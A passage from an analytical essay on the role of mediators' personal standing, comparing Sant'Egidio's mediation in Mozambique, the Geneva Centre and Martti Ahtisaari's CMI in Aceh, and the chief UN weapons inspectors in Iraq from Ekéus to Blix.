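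Vines dates Sant'Egidio's first direct contacts with Renamo to 1982, when the community helped negotiate the release of priests and nuns whom the rebels were holding captive. Mario Giro, who worked on the later talks, dates the first contacts to 1986 in the Berkley Center's *A Discussion with Mario Giro, Director for International Affairs, Community of Sant'Egidio* (2008). The relationship may therefore have been limited for some years after the captives' release.

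The community had more to offer the government. Riccardi and Matteo Zuppi, a Roman priest, went to Maputo, the capital, in 1984 to discuss aid. According to the Berkley Center's *Mozambique* (2013), the aid filled three aircraft and two ships and surprised officials who were still suspicious of Catholics. Two members of the community died in armed attacks during this period. In 1985 Sant'Egidio arranged for President Samora Machel to meet the Pope, although Machel refused to make the formal request that the Vatican required.

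### How the talks came to Rome

Gonçalves, meanwhile, was getting to know the rebels' leader, Afonso Dhlakama. According to Sengulane and Gonçalves in *A calling for peace*, Machel's successor, Joaquim Chissano, allowed church leaders to approach Renamo from December 1987, provided that nobody mistook the contacts for negotiations. In May 1988 Gonçalves and several other clergymen met Dhlakama in the bush near Gorongosa, in central Mozambique. Chissano was angry that they had gone without telling him, but he agreed that the war could end only through dialogue with Renamo's leaders inside the country.

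In Nairobi the following year, the churchmen gave Renamo the government's twelve principles without comment and took back a sixteen-point reply. When either side asked them about the other, they refused to answer and told the two sides to talk directly. If Kydd is right that a pure peacemaker's assurances are worth little, the churchmen gave up little by refusing.

The two sides then could not agree on a mediator. As the IEEI's *The Road to Peace* (1996) explains, Renamo would not accept Zimbabwe, whose troops were fighting for the government. The government would accept Kenya, which had been helping Renamo, only if Zimbabwe had equal status.

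In June 1990 the British businessman Tiny Rowland, who ran the mining and farming company Lonrho, flew Dhlakama to Malawi to meet three Mozambican ministers. Dhlakama changed his mind after landing, and the ministers waited eleven hours for him, according to Conciliation Resources. Rowland blamed a Kenyan official for telling Dhlakama that the Zimbabweans meant to kill him.

Within days, Renamo's head of foreign relations, Raúl Domingos, was in Rome asking Sant'Egidio to mediate, and Chissano told the Italian ambassador that he would send a delegation. Rome was chosen partly because other options had been ruled out. Like many charities and small states, Sant'Egidio had no troops in Mozambique and no border with it. Its advantage over them was that both sides already knew its people and Dhlakama had visited Rome at its invitation that February.

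### Two heads of fish

Some of the delegates first met informally at a World Cup football match. At the formal opening on 8 July, Riccardi quoted Pope John XXIII on looking for what unites people instead of what divides them, and addressed the two delegations as brothers from one Mozambican family. Their first joint statement adopted the phrase, but they still disagreed about almost everything else. The government wanted a ceasefire before any political discussion, while Renamo would not disarm without constitutional changes and international guarantees.

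At this stage Sant'Egidio was only the host. In the Community of Sant'Egidio's *A miracle of two fish* (2002), its spokesman, Mario Marazziti, recalls a lunch in August 1990 at which the heads of the two delegations, Domingos and the transport minister, Armando Guebuza, sat down alone together for the first time. In Mozambique the person at the head of the table gets the head of the fish, so the hosts grilled two fish and gave each man a head. By the end of the afternoon, the two men had agreed that their hosts should become the official mediators.

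Two of the four mediators, Riccardi and Zuppi, came from the community. Gonçalves, by then an archbishop, joined because he knew Renamo and had contacts in Italy. Mario Raffaelli, a socialist member of parliament, represented the Italian government and co-ordinated the team.

Personal trust in the mediators mattered most at three points. It got the delegations to Rome after the failure in Malawi. It then helped keep them there. The talks broke down regularly, and Vines thinks the community's close links with both parties kept the process on track. It mattered again in the last three days, when the two sides were arguing over who would govern Renamo's territory until the elections. The Community of Sant'Egidio's *Mozambique / Twenty years after the signing of the peace agreement* (2012) describes the solution. The government kept sovereignty over the whole country but appointed administrators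 from whichever side held each area. A joint body that included the mediators would settle disputed cases, which meant each side had agreed to let them help decide cases it might lose.

It is harder to tell how far Guebuza and Domingos came to trust each other. They led their delegations throughout the talks. Giro says that many strong friendships formed and that Guebuza "became close to us", but he was speaking of friendship with the hosts, who also gave nearly all the warm descriptions of the talks. Critics at the time thought Sant'Egidio too close to one party or the other. The Berkley Center, which admires the community, concludes that Sant'Egidio did not directly influence the substantive compromises.

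### Money, guarantees and peacekeepers

Marazziti writes that the mediators had no money to pressure the parties with, and that this weakness gave them credibility. He puts the total cost of the process at $1.35 million, of which the Italian government paid $1 million and Sant'Egidio paid the rest.

Others spent more freely. An Italian diplomat told Conciliation Resources that he had "a bag full of cash for eventualities", because demands came in at all hours. Tiny Rowland had paid Renamo since early in the war to leave Lonrho's property alone. He now let Dhlakama use the company jet, and in January 1992 he helped bring Dhlakama together with Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's president, whose soldiers Dhlakama had feared. In Conciliation Resources' *The Mozambican peace process in perspective*, Vines argues that the talks might have dragged on without Rowland's money, and that Italy had to add inducements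 to make the agreement hold. Marazziti's claim fairly describes Sant'Egidio, but the mediation as a whole did not lack money.

Renamo also wanted an assurance that the government would keep its word once the rebels had disarmed, which Riccardi could not give. Outside governments could do more, because Mozambique depended heavily on foreign aid and would have suffered for cheating in front of its donors. The accord's text, in the Community of Sant'Egidio's *Mozambique* (1992), lists the United States, France, Portugal, Britain and the United Nations as observers, and Italy's foreign minister attended the signing. Raffaelli's place on the team had linked the talks to a state from the start. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, called this mixture of official and private peacemaking the "Italian formula".

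The UN then sent several thousand peacekeepers in a mission known as ONUMOZ. The mission supervised the demobilisation of both armies and verified the elections of October 1994, which Frelimo won. It also managed a fund, to which Italy contributed the most, that helped Renamo become a political party. Fighters who disarmed needed some protection in case the other side did not, and friendship between negotiators in Rome could not provide that.

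Seppälä borrows a distinction between capability leverage, which comes from material resources such as money and troops, and credibility leverage, which comes from intangible ones such as honesty and moral standing. She argues that faith-based mediators are strong in credibility leverage. Religion shaped Sant'Egidio's conduct in Rome. Its members were volunteers who continued their daily prayers and their work among the poor during the negotiations, and Giro says they could wait because their livelihoods did not depend on success. But the community's faith did not count in its favour with Frelimo in 1977, and its shipments of food probably did more to change officials' minds.

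### Drought, lost patrons and stalemate

The IEEI offers a much less personal explanation of the peace. By 1990 the government was losing the Soviet support its army relied on. South Africa, which was dismantling apartheid, cut Renamo's supply lines. A severe drought then threatened the rural population that fed Renamo's fighters. The IEEI concludes that exhaustion and a lack of resources, together with pressure at home and abroad, led the two sides to make peace.

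Neither army could win. In 1985 Zimbabwean troops captured Renamo's headquarters at Casa Banana, in the Gorongosa mountains, and Dhlakama barely escaped. But the Mozambican army generally could not hold the bases its allies took, and the rebels came back. *Landscape after battle* (1992) reports that by August 1992 the government was neither paying nor feeding its soldiers, and that some of them had blocked roads and railways during a two-week strike.

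The timing of the talks supports the IEEI's account. Apart from a partial ceasefire in December 1990, the delegations achieved little until late 1991, when the drought and the loss of outside support began to affect them. The same four mediators served before and after, so their relationships with the parties cannot explain the change of pace. Marazziti thinks the slow pace helped, because it gave guerrillas time to learn to be politicians. Gonçalves was less comfortable with it, and in September 1992, with the talks at an impasse and mass starvation threatening, he wondered whether either side felt any urgency.

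Marazziti's best reply is Angola, another former Portuguese colony where outside powers had backed both sides. Its government and rebels signed a peace agreement in 1991 and were at war again the next year, so the end of the Cold War was clearly not enough to bring peace by itself. But Angola's rebels had diamonds to sell, which Renamo did not, and the UN had sent only a few hundred observers there. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of Sant'Egidio from the effects of Mozambique's poorer rebels and larger UN mission. The most likely explanation is that hardship forced both parties towards an agreement, while Sant'Egidio gave them somewhere to negotiate when every neighbouring government was unacceptable to one side or the other.

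### The fighting returns

Small-scale fighting between Renamo and government forces broke out again in 2012. Renamo complained about the distribution of power and state revenue, and many of its former fighters had never received pensions. Disarmament had also been incomplete. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *A Success Story Gone Wrong?* describes how opinion about the 1992 settlement shifted as a result.

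Guebuza was president of Mozambique at the time. His friendship with the mediators in Rome had not prevented the new conflict and did not lead him to call them back. Renamo asked for foreign mediators and suggested Zuppi among others, but Guebuza preferred to keep outsiders away. Domingos could not help either, because Renamo had expelled him in 2000. Any understanding he and Guebuza had reached in 1990 no longer connected the organisations they had represented.

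Five Mozambicans, four of them religious leaders, mediated instead. They helped produce a ceasefire in 2014, but Renamo rejected the result of that year's election and the violence resumed. In October 2015 the five persuaded Dhlakama to leave his hiding place in the mountains and travel with them to his house in Beira. The next day government forces surrounded the house and disarmed his bodyguards. Dhlakama had come out at the mediators' urging and would not work with them again, though they did not command the police.

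The next talks, in 2016, had a dozen mediators and took place at the Avenida, a luxury hotel in Maputo. Raffaelli, whose record in Rome had helped to get him appointed, returned as a mediator for the European Union, and Sant'Egidio also sent a representative. Some Mozambicans felt that the veterans of 1992 were too concerned with protecting their earlier achievement. Dhlakama complained that the mediators had met the new president, Filipe Nyusi, in person but had only telephoned him, and Raffaelli's record could not make up for the lack of a visit. The talks ended that winter without an agreement.

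### Thirty-five journeys to Gorongosa

Nyusi and Dhlakama began talking by telephone and agreed on a truce on 26 December 2016. They asked four people to help them: Mirko Manzoni, the Swiss ambassador; Neha Sanghrajka, a Kenyan mediator; Jonathan Powell, a former British official; and Eduardo Namburete, a Renamo politician. Sanghrajka (2024), in *Mozambique*, describes their approach as "peace listening". She and Manzoni travelled 35 times to Dhlakama's base, about 1,000 kilometres from Maputo, and walked the last stretch with a rebel escort. The visits suited Dhlakama, who was often influenced by the last person he had spoken to, as Vines wrote after Dhlakama's death.

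The mediators also had the two sides carry out partial agreements during the negotiations. Government troops withdrew from several positions around Gorongosa, and in August 2017 Nyusi went into the bush to meet Dhlakama. The other side could observe each step, so the leaders did not have to rely only on what Manzoni and Sanghrajka told them.

Sanghrajka helped to devise the method, so she naturally thinks well of it. But she and Powell had also taken part in the failed Avenida talks. Their characters had presumably not changed by the following month, but the arrangement had, with a small team now working discreetly for two leaders who had chosen it and who spoke to each other directly. Both leaders also had practical reasons to settle. Foreign donors had suspended aid to the government in 2016 after a scandal over its debts, and Renamo's fighters were growing old, with an average age of 55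 when they eventually demobilised.

### After Dhlakama

Dhlakama died suddenly in May 2018. Manzoni later said it felt as if everything was lost. Nyusi gave his old enemy an official funeral, and the mediators arranged for him to meet Renamo's interim leader, Ossufo Momade. Sanghrajka dates their meeting to nine days after the funeral, while other accounts put it in July and describe months of delay. Parliament nevertheless passed the constitutional changes Dhlakama had negotiated, and on 6 August 2019 Nyusi and Momade signed the Maputo Accord. Zuppi was among the witnesses.

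The negotiations continued after Dhlakama's death, but Momade did not inherit all of his authority over Renamo's men. Vines notes that Dhlakama had never allowed anyone to plan for a successor. In mid-2019 a former Renamo officer, Mariano Nhongo, formed a breakaway group that demanded Momade's resignation and carried out about 57 attacks by the end of 2020. Manzoni and Sanghrajka also approached the group's senior members but did not win over Nhongo, who died in a clash with government forces in 2021. Ninety of his followers then joined the disarmament programme.

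A month before the signing, the UN secretary-general had made Manzoni his personal envoy, so Manzoni also oversaw the implementation of the agreement he had negotiated. This continuity helped with pensions, which the accord did not mention. Manzoni and Sanghrajka had been working on them since early in the talks, and the government extended pension rights to eligible former fighters in March 2023. By that June, all 5,221 fighters covered by the accord had disarmed. The main challenger in the disputed election of October 2024 was a politician who had left Renamo. The election set off months of deadly unrest, but Renamo did not go back to war. When Nyusi left office the following January, neither of the two men who had begun the process by telephone still led his side.

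## Martti Ahtisaari and the Aceh talks

Between 2000 and 2005, two private organisations, one after the other, mediated the war in Aceh, an Indonesian province at the northern tip of Sumatra. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM), whose leaders lived in exile in Sweden, had fought for the province's independence since 1976. Estimates of the dead range from 9,000 to 15,000.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, based in Geneva, obtained two ceasefires, and both collapsed. The Crisis Management Initiative (CMI), which the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had founded in 2000, then took seven months to reach a settlement that has held for twenty years. Both organisations dealt with the same adversaries and the same dispute, so comparing them shows the effect of a mediator's standing more clearly than comparing Brahimi's two wars does, although much else changed between the two efforts.

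### Two ceasefires

Accounts differ on how the Centre became involved. *Resolving armed conflict* (Higgins and Daly, 2010) says that President Abdurrahman Wahid approached it in November 1999. According to *Conflict Resolution in Aceh in Light of Track One and a Half* (Heiling, 2008), the Centre, which had never mediated before, looked for a conflict to work on and chose Aceh. Indonesia had just lost East Timor after a UN-supervised referendum and would not accept UN involvement in Aceh. The Centre's obscurity helped it more than a reputation would have. *Non-Governmental Organizations in Mediation* (Todd, 2011) explains that the government accepted the Centre because it was small, little known and had no national interest to pursue.

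The Centre's founder, Martin Griffiths, tried to form personal relationships with each side's representatives. He started with humanitarian questions, hoping that agreement on these would build enough trust to discuss the political ones. The two sides signed a Humanitarian Pause in May 2000 and a Cessation of Hostilities Agreement in December 2002. Neither document settled whether Aceh would stay in Indonesia. The government took the talks as confirmation that it would, while GAM took them as a step towards independence.

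The Centre also had to police the second ceasefire, through a Joint Security Committee that it ran. Accord's *Reconfiguring politics* (2008), a collection of articles by participants and observers, describes how the committee became paralysed. In February 2003 the army's representatives rejected two findings against the government. GAM then blocked a finding against its own side, and by March the security forces were inciting mobs to attack the committee's offices. In May the government declared martial law and began its largest offensive in Aceh, with some 35,000 troops.

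Before the second ceasefire, the Centre had the help of prestigious former diplomats and military men from Sweden, Thailand, the United States and Yugoslavia. Known as the Wise Men, they urged both sides to sign. According to Heiling, Griffiths admitted that the idea had come from the US State Department. The Wise Men may have helped to get the signatures, but the ceasefire broke down within months.

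### A friendship from Makassar

In early 2004 Jusuf Kalla, then a minister in Jakarta, asked his deputy, Farid Husain, to look for ways to end the war. According to International Crisis Group's *Aceh* (2005), Husain had taught at the state university in Makassar, in South Sulawesi, where his family became close to the family of Juha Christensen, a Finnish businessman who had spent five years there. Christensen knew the GAM leaders in Sweden. Husain flew to Finland in February 2004, and the two friends contacted Ahtisaari.

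Christensen had approached GAM on his own initiative. He told Simanjuntak (2009), in *Juha Christensen*, that he first met its officials eight months after visiting Aceh in October 2002, and gave them a ninety-minute PowerPoint presentation on why peace was possible. He felt accepted, though they were "a little hesitant". Two of GAM's negotiators, M. Nur Djuli and Nurdin Abdul Rahman, recall in Accord that their leaders were cool towards him because he had no record of resolving conflicts and they still hoped that the Centre could bring Indonesia back to the table. They later took him seriously because he was close to the Indonesian leadership, especially Kalla, and could bring in Ahtisaari.

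This chain began with the rapport between Husain and Christensen, which gave Kalla a discreet channel to the exiles. That rapport did not extend to GAM, which valued Christensen for his access, much as Dobrynin valued Kissinger.

Ahtisaari came to the Aceh talks with a reputation from earlier diplomatic work. He had led the UN mission that oversaw Namibia's transition to independence, and in 1999 he had joined Chernomyrdin's mission to Milošević. His Nobel Peace Prize came in 2008, too late to have influenced the parties in Helsinki. In *Delivering peace for Aceh*, an interview published by Conciliation Resources, he says that he did not know the parties personally and knew about the conflict "only in very broad terms".

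Kalla also tried a different set of go-betweens in 2004. Aceh's governor, Abdullah Puteh, who was in prison on corruption charges, told him that Aceh and Indonesia were like a couple planning to marry who needed the right *seulangke*, or go-between, to settle the bride price. Puteh recommended a contractor, Rusli Bintang, who had several telephone conversations with GAM's field commander, Muzakkir Manaf. That October, Kalla's men and two junior GAM members signed a nine-point deal in Malaysia. It offered plantation land, about $6 million and two Boeing jets for the provincial government. GAM's leaders in Sweden had not taken part, and the movement's representative in Malaysia rejected it. Whatever rapport Bintang had was with people who could not commit the movement, while Christensen knew the people who could.

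On 24 December 2004 Christensen sent both sides an invitation to Helsinki. The tsunami struck two days later.

### Five rounds in Finland

The delegations met five times between 27 January and 17 July 2005. Djuli and Rahman, in their article for Conciliation Resources, recall Ahtisaari telling them in the first round that this was not a negotiation between equals and that they should not "smuggle in ideas of independence or referendum". They retorted that they were his guests and would pack their bags if he did not want them. They had an alternative, because Norwegian diplomats had already approached them several times. Ahtisaari apologised for his bluntness the next day. The round still failed, because Indonesia rejected GAM's offer of a ceasefire and insisted on "autonomy", a word GAM associated with murder and impunity.

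Indonesia's chief negotiator, Hamid Awaluddin, remembers even stronger language. In his account for Conciliation Resources, Ahtisaari told GAM it would not get independence in his lifetime and that he would use all his influence to stop Europe and the world from supporting it.

By Kydd's argument about warnings, GAM had reason to discount Ahtisaari's warning, since he had taken Jakarta's side on the main question. But Kydd's mediator reports what the enemy will do, whereas Ahtisaari was mostly saying what he would do himself. His warning was believable because he was hostile to independence and European governments listened to him. The same words from Griffiths would have had much less effect.

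Ahtisaari also set the rule that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. This made every concession provisional, so GAM could discuss remaining in Indonesia without committing to it and withdraw the offer if the talks collapsed. The rule also created momentum. Negotiators told Heiling they set hard questions aside and soon found they had compromised on about 70 per cent of the issues. When the talks nearly broke down at the end, GAM's delegates felt it would be irresponsible to lose that progress over one remaining dispute. Ahtisaari thought the rule worked only because both sides were disciplined and did not leak.

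The breakthrough came in the second round, partly by luck. GAM first proposed a fifteen-year ceasefire followed by a referendum, which Indonesia rejected. That evening GAM's delegates contacted their field commanders and waited about six hours for permission to propose "self-government" instead. The same evening, Ahtisaari said on Finnish television that Aceh had a great chance of peace if it received self-government. The delegates were not sure they had understood the Finnish word, so they asked him the next day and then adopted the term. Djuli and Rahman admit that it meant autonomy in many ways, but the delegates could accept it.

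The delegations gradually got to know each other. At first Ahtisaari tended to answer questions GAM had put to the Indonesians, but later the two sides preferred to negotiate directly. Awaluddin credits "deep personal relations" with solving problems the delegations could not settle at the table. According to PACTA, an organisation Christensen later managed, the parties also met unofficially in Lahti, his home town, the day after one round of talks ended.

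In the last round, Indonesia refused to allow local political parties, and GAM's delegates packed their computers and told Christensen they were leaving. He delayed them for a few hours by insisting that he had the right to keep them until five o'clock and refusing to provide transport. The delegates asked the Indonesians once more, and an Indonesian minister telephoned Kalla, who ordered the minister to accept a compromise wording.

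### What else had changed by 2005

Apart from the mediator, at least six things differed between the two attempts.

| | The Centre, 2000–2003 | CMI, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Ceasefire first, political status later | Outline of a political settlement first |
| Government | Presidents who struggled to control opponents of the talks | A president and vice-president committed to a deal, with the armed forces commander's support |
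| GAM | Expanding its control of the province at the outset | On the defensive after two years of military operations |
| Foreign attention | High after East Timor, then fading | Very high after the tsunami |
| Monitors | A joint committee under the Centre | A European and Southeast Asian mission |
| Disputes over compliance | No final authority | A binding ruling by CMI's chairman |

The tsunami killed some 170,000 people in Aceh and filled the province with foreign aid workers, whose governments wanted the fighting to stop. Kalla asked seven ambassadors to have their governments press GAM's leaders to negotiate. Before the disaster, both sides had already told Christensen that they were ready to talk, so the tsunami did not create the process, but it gave them much more to lose by walking out. It was not enough by itself to bring peace. The tsunami also devastated the coast of Sri Lanka,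 where the government was again at war with the Tamil Tigers by 2006.

GAM was also weaker. By mid-2004 the army claimed to have killed almost 2,000 fighters and captured or forced the surrender of about 3,400 more, though nobody could verify the figures. International Crisis Group found that the offensive had disrupted GAM's supply lines and left it with little strength in the towns. The government was winning, but its new president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, later put the cost at $130 million a year.

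Yudhoyono is the best evidence that moving the same person to a more powerful office can matter more than bringing in someone new. As a minister, he had worked for the 2002 ceasefire and won over President Megawati Sukarnoputri and some of his fellow generals, but he could not stop the army from wrecking it. As president from October 2004, he removed a leading opponent of compromise from the top of the army and persuaded the military to support the talks.

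The new order of the agenda drew partly on the Centre's experience. In a summary of Edward Aspinall's study of the agreement, the East-West Center attributes the failure of the earlier ceasefires largely to the decision to leave Aceh's status for open-ended talks. With the main question unresolved, neither side could trust the other to use the ceasefire honestly. CMI's staff studied those failures and avoided repeating them. Any competent mediator could have drawn the same lesson, although an unknown one might have found it harder to hold both parties to the new order.

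### What Ahtisaari's standing could add

CMI did better than the Centre with much less money from the European Commission, which granted it at most €269,375 for the Helsinki talks after giving the Centre €2.3 million in 2002. CMI was also hardly a stronger institution. It had nine staff in 2004, and its former policy director, Antje Herrberg, describes it in Accord as more or less an extension of Ahtisaari's office. The parties who relied on CMI were therefore relying mainly on him.

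Ahtisaari's standing mattered most in getting the monitors. Many officials in Brussels thought Aceh too remote and risky for a European Union mission. Pieter Feith, a senior official at the EU Council and a longtime friend of Ahtisaari's, told Herrberg that if Ahtisaari believed in the opportunity, "I was ready to support him". Ahtisaari did not want CMI to take on the role because he thought private organisations should not monitor peace agreements, as the Centre had learned from bad experience.

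GAM had to rely on the monitoring mission before it existed. In the last round of talks, GAM wanted no more than 4,000 Indonesian soldiers to stay in Aceh, while Jakarta wanted 25,000. The mediators came back with 14,700, plus 9,200 police. GAM's delegates were shocked, but voted to accept after CMI strongly assured them that the monitors would hold the army to external defence. European observers had attended the last two rounds, which made the promise more credible. But the Commission did not circulate its proposal for financing the mission until 18 July, the day after the talks ended. By then GAM had already conceded on troop numbers on the word of Ahtisaari, whom it considered well placed to secure help from others.

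The Aceh Monitoring Mission began work on 15 September under Feith, with Christensen as an adviser. The EU ran it with five Southeast Asian countries, Norway and Switzerland. By the end of the year GAM had surrendered 840 weapons, and 25,890 soldiers and 5,792 police had left the province. Under the agreement, Ahtisaari, as chairman of CMI's board, would make the final decision on any dispute the mission could not settle. Both parties had agreed to let him rule against them, even though he had denied GAM independence and had flown to Jakarta in May to demand that Indonesia remove army units GAM accused of atrocities.

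Outside assessments give Ahtisaari much of the credit. Braud and Grevi (2005), in *The EU mission in Aceh*, write that his "authoritative involvement" contributed much to the outcome. International Crisis Group praises his "authority and personality", though he is its former chairman. Ahtisaari himself said, more modestly, that the conflict was riper in 2005 than in 2000, that a mediator has to be lucky, and that he could act only as a midwife to a peace the parties were ready for.

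He was probably right about the parties' willingness, which came from the war and the election in Jakarta. The Wise Men's experience supports this, since their prestige got both sides to sign an agreement in 2002 when neither was ready to compromise, and it soon collapsed. Ahtisaari's standing best explains the speed of the talks and the quality of the guarantees. Those may have been decisive, because the previous ceasefire had failed for lack of a referee that both sides would obey. But there were only two attempts, and they differed in so many ways that nobody can say how Griffiths would have done in 2005.

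### Twenty years later

The monitors left in December 2006, when Acehnese voters elected Irwandi Yusuf, a former GAM strategist, as governor. By then, Indonesia's parliament had passed a law on governing Aceh that omitted some of what the agreement promised. Djuli and Rahman still complained about the gaps in 2008, when they held public office in Aceh. The UK government's *Indonesia case study* calls the settlement a "sticky" bargain between elites that has largely held without resolving every grievance.

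The peace in Aceh has outlasted Ahtisaari, who died in October 2023. For the twentieth anniversary, Tanamal (2025) reported in *Aceh peace accord leaves a legacy of mutual understanding, dignity* that people still cite Aceh as a model from Sri Lanka to Afghanistan, though it has not always worked elsewhere. David Harland, who now heads the Centre, claims in *Twenty years of peace in Aceh, the fruits of dialogue* that its early work laid the foundations for the settlement. He has an interest in saying so, but CMI did learn from the Centre's mistakes, and several of the 2005 negotiators had taken part in the earlier talks.

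Harland also describes a recent test, a 2025 dispute between Aceh and the neighbouring province of North Sumatra over four small islands. President Prabowo Subianto, who had played no part in the Helsinki talks, held a cabinet meeting by video from Russia and awarded the islands to Aceh, without needing a Finnish mediator or a ruling from CMI.

On the Acehnese side, however, the people who made the peace were still in politics. The governor during the dispute was Muzakkir Manaf, the commander whom Kalla's men had tried to win over with land and aeroplanes in 2004. The settlement no longer depends on its mediator, but it is not yet clear how well it works under leaders who never fought for GAM.

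## The chief weapons inspectors: Ekéus, Butler, Blix and Grossi

The monitors in Aceh counted soldiers and weapons that the two sides had already agreed to remove. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had to look for weapons that the government denied having. They reported to the Security Council, which could lift sanctions, keep them or authorise force. A chief inspector therefore needs the inspected state to let his teams in and the governments that receive his reports to believe them.

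The UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) kept the same mandate when its chief changed. Rolf Ekéus of Sweden ran it from 1991 until mid-1997, and Richard Butler of Australia ran it for the next two years. The Security Council mostly supported UNSCOM under Ekéus, but under Butler the Council's members quarrelled over the commission, and Iraq stopped UNSCOM's work.

### A job for six months

The mandate came from Resolution 687 of April 1991, which ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. In return, the Security Council would lift the ban on Iraqi oil exports. Ekéus told Krasno (1998), in *Rolf Ekeus*, that everyone saw disarmament as a technical matter, because giving up the weapons left after the war seemed a minor concession for being able to sell oil again. He expected to finish in six months. The UN wanted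 a specialist from a country that had not been at the forefront of the coalition against Iraq. Ekéus had chaired the international negotiations on chemical weapons, and his country, Sweden, had sent only a field hospital.

Iraq obstructed Ekéus for six years. In *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* (Arms Control Today, 1997), an interview he gave as he left, he listed what Iraq had hidden, including a biological weapons programme, the nerve agent VX and a secret missile project. UNSCOM exposed the biological programme partly by showing that Iraq had imported many times more fermenters and growth media (the nutrients in which bacteria multiply) than its civilian industry could have needed. People could accept this finding without trusting Ekéus, because the import records did not match Iraq's own declarations.

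Trust in his discretion mattered more for obtaining such records. Companies that had supplied Iraq were afraid of exposure, and some of their governments feared Congress would punish them. Ekéus promised to keep their names secret, and did so through some "quite vigorous discussions" with members of Congress. Governments also began to give UNSCOM much more intelligence once they saw it could protect what it received. A successor could continue both policies, but informants would have to believe that he would.

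Ekéus's main counterpart in Baghdad was Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. In June 1996, after Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of several sites, the two agreed that only a small team would enter places Iraq considered sensitive. The compromise kept inspections going but gave Iraq something new to argue about. Hans Blix, who later ran UNSCOM's successor, told Pomper and Kerr in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that he found it hard to understand why Iraq had quibbled over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty.

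### Butler and a divided Council

Butler took over UNSCOM on 1 July 1997. Ten days earlier the Security Council had voted unanimously to demand Iraq's full cooperation. In October, Russia, China and France abstained on a new resolution that threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling. Iraq then ordered UNSCOM's American inspectors to leave, and in November the Council imposed the ban unanimously. Butler was in charge during both the October and November votes, so the division in October had more to do with how hard to press Iraq than with him.

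Butler's relations with Aziz were worse than Ekéus's. When Iraq refused to open its presidential sites, the secretary-general, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and personally agreed with Aziz that diplomats would accompany the inspectors. On 3 August Aziz demanded that Butler tell the Council that Iraq had disarmed. Butler refused because he could not verify it, and Iraq halted UNSCOM's disarmament work.

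That December Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and American and British aircraft began bombing the country the next day. The Russian and Chinese ambassadors blamed Butler personally and accused him of giving the Council a one-sided account. Butler told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that the attack had surprised him. He thought that his mistakes, if he had made any, were in telling the Council "too plainly or too truthfully" what was going on. This explanation flatters him, but the point behind it is reasonable. A plain statement of what UNSCOM and Iraq each did makes governments either act or explain why they will not, which elaborate diplomatic language lets them avoid.

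Iraq had accused Ekéus, too, of serving Washington. According to Butler, both his and Ekéus's reports concluded over the years that Iraq had never told the whole truth. The Council's response to that conclusion had begun to change before Butler arrived. Ekéus warned in 1997 that UNSCOM had become a victim of its own success, because some Council members believed everything was under control. Butler said Russia, China, France and Malaysia were among the members that simply wanted the Iraq problem to end. He thought they were uneasy about a world with a single superpower and had commercial interests in the region.

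The work had also changed, though the mandate had not. Ekéus explained to Scoblic and Rice (2000), in *Shifting Priorities*, that UNSCOM did two different jobs. One was monitoring known factories, where inspectors returned to check machines against a list, and this caused few clashes. Most confrontations happened when inspectors did their other job, searching places Iraq had not declared. According to Blix, UNSCOM had completed the vast majority of its weapons destruction by the end of 1994, and Iraq had declared nearly all of those weapons or the sites that held them. Ekéus could therefore show the Council large quantities of destroyed weapons, while Butler was left mainly with the gaps in Iraq's account.

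Butler also had to answer allegations that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for its own eavesdropping, which would have damaged any chairman. His bluntness probably made things worse, but a more tactful chairman would not have been enough to get the inspectors back in. Iraq did not readmit them when Butler left in June 1999. By then Russia, with Chinese support, regarded UNSCOM itself as finished and wanted another organisation to do the monitoring.

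### Why Ekéus could not come back

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, China and France abstained. Ekéus thought they had hardly any objection to the weapons provisions and mainly disliked the vague terms for ending sanctions. The resolution's wording was much politer than its predecessor's. It gave inspectors the power to search for and eliminate weapons only through a reference to Resolution 687, and Ekéus called its language that of "no suspicion".

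Annan considered about 25 people to lead UNMOVIC. Ekéus noticed that only one of them had the backing of his own government. Other governments recommended foreigners, because the job was so difficult that nobody wanted it. Ekéus asked Annan not to nominate him, but Annan did so in January 2000 to show that he took Iraq seriously. The United States strongly supported Ekéus, but Russia, China and France objected, and his candidacy failed.

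If the Council's support for UNSCOM before 1997 had rested on trust in Ekéus, it should have welcomed him as head of its new organisation. His character and record had not changed, and he had been in Washington as Sweden's ambassador during most of Butler's troubles. But his reputation, which recommended him to Washington, had become attached to an institution that three permanent members wanted to leave behind. Ekéus himself could see the argument that a Council with a new organisation had no reason to "take an UNSCOM hat". American enthusiasm for him cannot have reassured the three members.

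The Council settled on Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had directed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1981 to 1997. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Blix's record looked the weaker of the two, since his inspectors had visited Iraq throughout the 1980s without discovering its secret nuclear programme. But he had worked alongside UNSCOM without belonging to it, and no permanent member objected strongly enough to block his appointment.

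Although Blix had been accepted in New York, Baghdad kept UNMOVIC out for more than two and a half years and let inspectors return only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening war. Blix told Pomper and Kerr that UNMOVIC then had a less difficult relationship with the Iraqis than UNSCOM had, and that they never denied it access. He put this down partly to manners. He believed the Iraqis were proud, and had said from the outset that his inspectors were not there to humiliate, harass or provoke them. This may have helped, but the more than 200,000 American and British troops who had gathered in the region by March 2003 gave Iraq a stronger reason to grant access.

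### The reports of 2003

Blix covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who had succeeded him at the IAEA, covered nuclear weapons. They reported to the Council together.

| Date | Blix | ElBaradei |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Iraq gave access to sites but had not genuinely accepted disarmament | No evidence so far that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme |
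| 14 February | Access remained prompt, many items remained unaccounted for, and one type of missile exceeded the permitted range | Still no evidence, though some questions remained open |
| 7 March | Iraq had begun destroying those missiles, and the remaining tasks would take months | Documents on a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and there was no sign of a revived programme |

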